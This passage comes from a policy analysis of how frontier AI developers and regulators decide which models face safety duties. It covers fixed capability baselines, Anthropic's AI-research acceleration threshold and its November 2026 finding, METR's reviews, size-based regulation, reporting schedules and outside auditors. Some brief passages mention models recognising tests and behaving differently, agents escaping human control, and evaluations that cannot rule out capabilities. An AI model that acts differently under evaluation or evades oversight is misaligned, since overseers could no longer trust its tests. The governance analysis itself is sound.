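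Anthropic has used 2023 as a fixed baseline for capability thresholds. In its 2025 policy, it compared what an attacker with money, up to a year and no special expertise could do with full access to a model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. Under its 2026 policy, a model reaches the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons if it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would have needed with only the best AI models of 2023.

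An invented example shows why the baseline date matters. Suppose 10% of novice teams can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and a developer decides that a rise of 25 percentage points counts as meaningful help. If each new release raises the success rate by six points, no model comes near the threshold when compared with the release before it, but the fifth release crosses it when compared with 2021, with a rise of 30 points. A rival's release does not change the 2021 baseline, so any later model that helps as much also crosses the threshold, even if it only matches last year's leader.

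A threshold that describes a fixed task works in much the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not reach the High level in any of its three areas. Less than sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra. OpenAI had released many models in between, but it could still see the total change because it used the same definition.

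The threshold in that definition can still rise over time, because a Critical model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many "hardened" systems, and systems become harder to attack as defenders use AI to repair them. This is easier to justify than a threshold set by comparison with the latest model, because better defences reduce the danger.

Baselines tied to a past year are difficult to use in experiments. A trial needs a control group that works only with the tools of 2021 or 2023, but volunteers today may have learned some of their biology from chatbots. If the control group does better than people would have done in the baseline year, the model's help looks smaller than it is, and this error probably grows every year. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make. A developer could run the control group once and reuse the results,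 but it would need a new group whenever it changed the task.

### Who gets tested

A fixed threshold applies to every model in principle, but a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. Another rule has to determine which models are tested, and that rule often compares the new model with an earlier one.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set fixed danger thresholds, with 2023 as the baseline for weapons, but applied them only to models that staff had first found "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed.

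OpenAI's general rule covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, without making an explicit comparison. Staff still have to estimate that chance before they have the results, and the obvious evidence is how earlier models did. Suppose the developer in the laboratory example last ran the trial on its first release, which added six points. If each later model seemed only slightly better than the one before, the staff could sincerely believe that the fifth had no plausible chance of reaching 25. They would then skip the trial, even though the threshold was set correctly.

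One partial solution is to set a lower threshold that is easy to test. In 2025 Anthropic considered both of its AI research thresholds ruled out if a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that failed at those could not automate a researcher's job. This checkpoint was fixed and fairly easy to measure, but it could rule out danger only while models failed it. Once they passed, Anthropic had to test for the full thresholds, which was much harder.

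### What a test can rule out

To show that a model is below a threshold, a developer needs to know the most anyone could get it to do, but tests show only what the testers got it to do. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what people may later do with a model.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the tests are meant to find an upper bound on a model's capabilities. It recommends a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much a model's score would rise with better techniques. Suppose a model scores 56 on a test with a warning level of 65, and better prompting and tools could add ten points. The model passes if there is no buffer, but with a ten-point buffer the developer has to treat the score as 66 and call in its experts. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account and reassesses its tests as needed,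 but its framework does not specify a buffer.

The commentary also finds the High level in biology unclear, because OpenAI does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to make a weapon. Even when a date fixes the baseline, the developer still has to decide how much help crosses the threshold.

Automated tests also stop being useful when they become too easy for models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, most of the benchmarks behind the model's overall capability score were too easy for it, which made the score less certain. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator, raise the same problem for the abilities that matter for AI research, which they found in November were becoming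 harder to measure.

When existing tests can no longer measure a model's capabilities, companies ask their staff. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic surveyed 18 researchers about Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist. That answer is hard to interpret, because the researcher may have had a job that was unusually easy to automate, or may have been better than the others at using the model.

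Productivity surveys have similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

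Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers all the available evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and may conclude that a model is below a threshold if its automated results are below the warning levels. Anthropic's 2025 policy resolved doubts by assuming that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, strengthening its security in August while it was still unsure and confirming the Critical level within four weeks. A company that takes precautions when it is unsure will sometimes protect a harmless model unnecessarily, but that mistake is much less serious than failing to protect a dangerous one.

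### How Anthropic's AI research threshold changed

Companies can also rewrite a fixed threshold. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 because models that speed up their own development could outpace the company's ability to evaluate them. It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the threshold again in April and July.

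| Policy | What a model, or the company's progress, must reach | Comparison with the past |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (version 2.2), lower level | The model can fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic | None |
| May 2025 (version 2.2), higher level | The world's best model gains as much effective compute in one year as in two average years | The average from early 2018 to early 2024 |
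| July 2026 (version 3.4), first route | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | None |
| July 2026 (version 3.4), second route | Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate, plausibly because of AI | The fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, and the rate Anthropic would expect |

The July 2026 version no longer has requirements that take effect when a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, although Anthropic concedes in it that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

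The comparison with the past has also become less precise. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements after pre-training were worth about threefold. Together these make about 35-fold a year. Fitting two such years of progress into one would mean a gain of 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The estimates were open to dispute, but the comparison period had a definite start and end.

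The July 2026 policy gives no dates. The baseline is the fastest rate over at least three generations of models "in the absence of significant AI contributions", and Anthropic decides when those contributions became significant, so the threshold can move. Suppose progress speeds up 1.4-fold every year, and each year Anthropic concludes that AI's help was not yet significant. The previous year's rate can then become the new baseline, so progress never reaches twice the baseline, even though after three years it is 2.7 times as fast as at the start.

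The choice of baseline would matter even if the company made every judgment in good faith. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year before reasoning models and by 15 a year after them, and now rises by 25. Progress is now 2.5 times as fast as in the first period but only about 1.7 times as fast as in the second.

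Anthropic revised the threshold in July partly to clarify that it would not be met if AI dramatically sped up research but the overall rate of progress stayed the same because other sources of progress slowed down. Anthropic excluded this case because there could be strong reasons to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. It is trying to detect the start of a feedback loop in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster, and it says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

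#### Why doubled progress is a late signal

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, progress is normally ninefold a year, with compute and better methods each contributing a factor of three. Doubling that rate means 81-fold progress in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, better methods have to contribute the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of improvement in methods at the normal rate.

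Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to have them. If both matter equally, making progress on methods two to three times as fast requires researchers to work about four to nine times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, puts the current figure at perhaps ten times because the easier discoveries have already been made. The estimate is very uncertain, though informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about twelve.

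The company's research could therefore change greatly before the threshold takes effect. Kwa (2026), also of METR, estimated in July that coding agents had already more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the estimate, which starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024 and assumes that the code was as good as before.

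OpenAI's Critical level would take effect later still. One way for a model to reach it is to cut the time for a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, to a fifth of what it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that the company could make about three years' worth of progress before crossing this threshold. For example, seven months at five times the speed would produce 35 months' worth. The paper also objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement". It proposes halting when a model can do tasks that take a person two months, with a 50% success rate, as measured by an independent body. That threshold would be clearer, but it would require building tests with tasks that long.

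### The determination of November 2026

In the public edition of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private edition, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private edition, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

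The public sentence was accurate if the figure was 1.97, but no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. A reader could therefore have mistaken a figure about equally likely to be above or below the threshold for one clearly below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

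METR published the review on November 5 together with a larger study of the company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

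The main public evidence of acceleration is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR roughly guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

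METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible concern when the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion.

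Anthropic had written in its S-1, the registration document for its planned public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended S-1 that it had done so. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Cotra had argued four days earlier that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold, since METR had found that progress had doubled and attributed most of the speedup to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimates had been rising for weeks, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in METR's study. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that Anthropic is trying to detect.) The last increase came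 from including unreleased models, which outsiders cannot see.

There are also good reasons for stopping short of "observed". The 1.9 figure comes from benchmarks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work. Anthropic's policy also requires progress to be double the rate the company would expect, which may mean the rate it would expect without AI's help. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI has sped it up by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. On that reading, METR's central estimates fall slightly short of double.

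Because the threshold included the words "observe or expect," Anthropic did not have to settle whether the figure was 1.7 or 2 before acting. With a threshold based only on past data, it would have detected the acceleration late. The wording also let the company choose the date, because nobody outside can check what it expected in August. Anthropic may find this kind of danger easier to admit than others, since investors like fast progress.

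The effect of the finding is less clear. Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration would have required security strong enough, at a minimum, to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights. The 2026 policy recommends that level of security for the whole industry, and promises research projects on security, monitoring of all critical AI development and external review. It requires review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Since Anthropic based its finding on future models, it could argue that no current model has crossed the threshold.

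### Imperfect tests or exact compute

Supporters can accept all these problems and still prefer capability thresholds to compute thresholds, because capability thresholds concern the harm itself. Training compute does not distinguish a model that is good at hacking from one that is good at translation, and a compute threshold misses models that become dangerous through better methods. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it knew to isolate the model and restrict its network access, which it would not have known to do from a compute figure.

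This argument is convincing for safeguards but less convincing for deciding which models to test, since a developer can count operations before it has any results. Compute is also easier for outsiders to estimate, though they are often wrong by a factor of two. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the speed of the company's progress, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3.

Some dangers can also be measured more reliably than others. A working attack on a hardened system proves that a model can produce one, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a better tester might succeed. Capability tests are therefore good at showing that a model has crossed a threshold but poor at showing that it has not. A developer that releases many slightly better models relies on a negative result each time it decides that a model does not need review by its experts.

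## Duties that do not depend on the model's label

Compute and capability thresholds both require someone to decide whether each model is in scope. Lawmakers and companies can make that decision matter less by placing duties on the developer as a whole or by requiring reports on a schedule. They can also leave the decision to someone outside the company.

### Duties on the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that US law on frontier AI should apply mainly to large developers, whatever models they make.

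They first argue that nobody has found a measurable property of models that is a good enough guide to danger. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which improved through reinforcement learning and by spending longer on each answer. The much smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. They also expect training compute to become harder to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether everything a model computes is training if it keeps learning after release. Two states could decide differently, and the same model would then be covered in only one of them.

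Legislators could make duties depend on the dangerous properties themselves, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan advise caution, because researchers disagree about how to measure these properties and because developers would have a reason not to look for them. If a company's duties begin only when it discovers that its model deceives people, it can avoid them by never checking. OpenAI's rule about models with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold has a milder form of this weakness.

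They also think the main purpose of regulation at this stage is to find out how large the risks are. A law that applies only after someone has found this out comes too late to help.

Some of the danger also lies outside any single model. A foreign state could steal a training method, or a disloyal employee could sabotage a company's security systems. Two models could be dangerous only when used together, such as a capable agent without secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it.

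Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies change more slowly than their products, so a test of company size would need updating less often. They compare AI developers with banks, many of which US law regulates as institutions. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. The comparison suits open-weight models less well than models that run on a developer's own servers, where the developer can change the safeguards at any time.

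In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered developer might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. It might also have to disclose major decisions made between those regular disclosures, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product. Under such a law, OpenAI could not have avoided a disclosure by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

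Deciding who has duties by comparing a budget with a fixed sum removes all four conditions that enable the incremental-release loophole. The test does not depend on a margin over another model, the existence of a stronger model, a choice of benchmark or a vague word like "significantly". However, the duty to disclose decisions between the regular reports would apply only to a "substantial" capability gain or added risk, which brings back the margin and the vague word.

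#### Choosing the size test

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. Legislators could count spending on compute alone, or cover every activity of any company that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold. California already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test for its heaviest duties. Four invented companies show how much the choice matters:

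| Company | Yearly R&D spending | Largest model (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Spends over $1 billion | Has a model above 10^26 FLOP | California's heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $5 billion | 10^27 | $3 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | $1.5 billion | 3 × 10^26 | $20 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient follower | $400 million | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | No | Yes | No |
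| Biology specialist | $100 million | 10^24 | $30 million | No | No | No |

Revenue is the weakest of these measures of danger, because investors can pay for a very large model long before it has customers. The compute test covers the follower, but regulators would again have to decide what counts as training compute. No test in the table covers the biology specialist. Even if it spent $2 billion, the sample wording might not apply to it, because that wording counts only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks.

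Spending also changes faster than Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. If compute grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and chips become 1.65 times as efficient, the largest training runs become about 2.8 times as expensive each year. At that rate, a company's budget would grow from $130 million to $1 billion in two years. Legislators would have to keep raising the spending threshold or let it cover more companies every year.

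#### Affiliates and small firms

A developer could try to avoid a size test by splitting into affiliates. Three affiliates that spend $400 million each would all be below the threshold, although together they spend $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US law already deals with this in other fields. Banking regulators look for common control, and labour law has a test for whether several companies form a single enterprise. They add that only five to ten US firms develop frontier systems, so an attempt to disguise one of them would be obvious. This answer is convincing, and a statute could add up the spending of all companies under common control.

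Ball and Ramakrishnan have much less to say about small firms with dangerous models. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law about the largest developers would not be enough. They concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest. They mention a separate set of rules if the firms were few enough, tight controls on the use and possession of powerful models, and heavy investment in protecting infrastructure. They fear the controls would threaten personal liberty. A follower that an industry-wide comparison never covers can therefore escape a size test too. Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate of about $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP suggests that this could happen soon, since a company could afford several such runs without spending $1 billion.

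### Duties on the calendar

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must cover every model that is publicly deployed on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. For these models, the schedule removes all four conditions, because inclusion does not depend on a comparison. A model that the company uses only internally must be included if its risks "significantly exceed" those in an earlier report, so its inclusion still depends on a margin, and "significantly" is vague. However, Anthropic promises to include any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

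The August 2026 report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in Mowshowitz's newsletter. A trigger based on public releases would not have revealed that Model 2 existed. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On an overall capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. A company free to choose its own measure could have used the index to call Model 2 a small step.

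Readers have to wait for this completeness. A model released the day after a coverage date can go without a Risk Report for about seven months, because the current report can take up to 30 days to appear and the next can follow up to six months later. In late 2026, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks. At that pace, a developer on Anthropic's schedule would release about seven models between reports three months apart, and about 15 between reports six months apart. Anthropic publishes system cards between reports and promises an earlier analysis of a model it judges "significantly more capable", but the full account of how the risks and safeguards fit together comes later.

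Safety problems can also stay hidden between reports. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The company's assessment of known chemical and biological weapons got worse as a result. A reporting schedule does not find such gaps, but it helps the public learn about them, because Anthropic must describe in each report any notable departure from the safeguards in the previous one.

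The wording leaves two smaller gaps. A model that Anthropic released and withdrew between two coverage dates would not have to appear in either report. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together and justify the grouping. If each model in a long series is similar to its neighbours, the company could group the whole series together, even if the first and last models differ greatly.

A more serious limit is that a schedule does not stop a release, because Anthropic can publish a model first and report on it afterwards. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's leaders chose to pause, and no reporting date forced them to. During such a pause, however, a schedule is more useful than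 a release trigger, since the next Risk Report is still due even if the company releases nothing.

### A judge other than the developer

Anthropic writes its own Risk Reports. Its chief executive conceded in a September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually determine which developers have to analyse their risks and whether the analyses are adequate. It adds that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers would not need a new one for every release.

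An outside judge removes two of the four conditions, because the developer no longer chooses the scale or decides what "significantly" means. The margin and the comparison point depend on the rule the judge applies. An auditor who compares each release with the previous one can approve a long series of small steps, just as a company's own panel can.

#### When a modified model counts as new

The judge must also know what counts as a change to a model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the terms "model" and "system" lack clear, consistent definitions. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs.

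This distinction helps decide which company is responsible for a problem, but it is a poor guide to danger. On this definition, GPT-5 Pro would not be a new model, even though its extra computing power may improve its results on biological tests. A quantized copy would be a new model because its parameters are different, even though it usually behaves almost identically to the original.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked on another approach, which is to judge whether a modified model is new by how its behaviour has changed. An invented example shows how a test of this kind could work:

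1. An auditor chooses 1,000 questions and gives them to the last fully assessed model twice. Because the model's answers vary at random, 80 change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.
2. The auditor gives the same questions to the modified model. Both models answer 500 correctly, so the average score has not moved.
3. The auditor compares the answers one by one. The modified model gets 150 questions wrong that the old model got right, and 150 right that the old model got wrong.

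In total, 300 answers changed, far more than the 80 expected by chance, even though the average shows no real change. If the new correct answers are mostly about handling viruses, the auditor has good reason to require a full assessment.

The auditor still needs a margin, and has to compare each model with a fixed reference point so that a series of small updates cannot stay below that margin. A large change may also be harmless, so the questions have to concern dangerous abilities and safeguards. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

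#### Who has tried outside review

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of outside review that does not depend on model releases. METR assessed the risk of AI agents operating beyond human control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Because the assessment covered a fixed period, nobody had to decide whether a particular model was new enough to include.

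Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, which also tested gpt-oss, and the consultancy Accenture are evaluators too. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. The evaluators advise and publish, but Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy.

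The developer can also control what outside reviewers publish. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review of the August report's section on misaligned models, although it redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR based that review only on the internal version of the report. It had much wider access for its November study, in which it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but not the evidence itself. Wider access may therefore improve an evaluator's understanding without allowing it to show the public more.

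Outside review also adds to the delay. METR published its review of the August report's AI research section almost twelve weeks after the report, so its finding that the July models had plausibly crossed a threshold came nearly four months after the coverage date. However, outside reviewers can correct a developer's account. After its review of the February report, METR published an updated version and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the changes it had anticipated.

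#### Government and industry judges

A regulator could have the power that evaluators lack. The European Commission can already designate a model that its developer considers out of scope. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by an advocacy group, asserts that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using unspecified criteria. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. If the criteria stay secret, developers cannot know in advance which updates need approval, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are also comparing models against a moving baseline.

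Officials may also lack independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently had officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, an independent division, report informally to a White House office. A government may have political reasons to approve or block an update, just as an AI company has a commercial reason to call one minor.

Other proposals would build outside judgment into law or industry rules. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include auditing and evaluators who work inside companies. A Lawfare article discusses a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers,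 subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The article says the main criticisms are capture by industry and stifling regulation, and argues that careful design can address both. Such a body would still need to define a "frontier developer", perhaps with a size test.

One objection to all these plans is that auditors cannot yet verify much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She worries that talk of verification is premature, and that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. This is a strong objection to asking an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one to asking whether a model has changed much since its last full assessment,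 because the auditor can run the same tests on both models and publish the scores.
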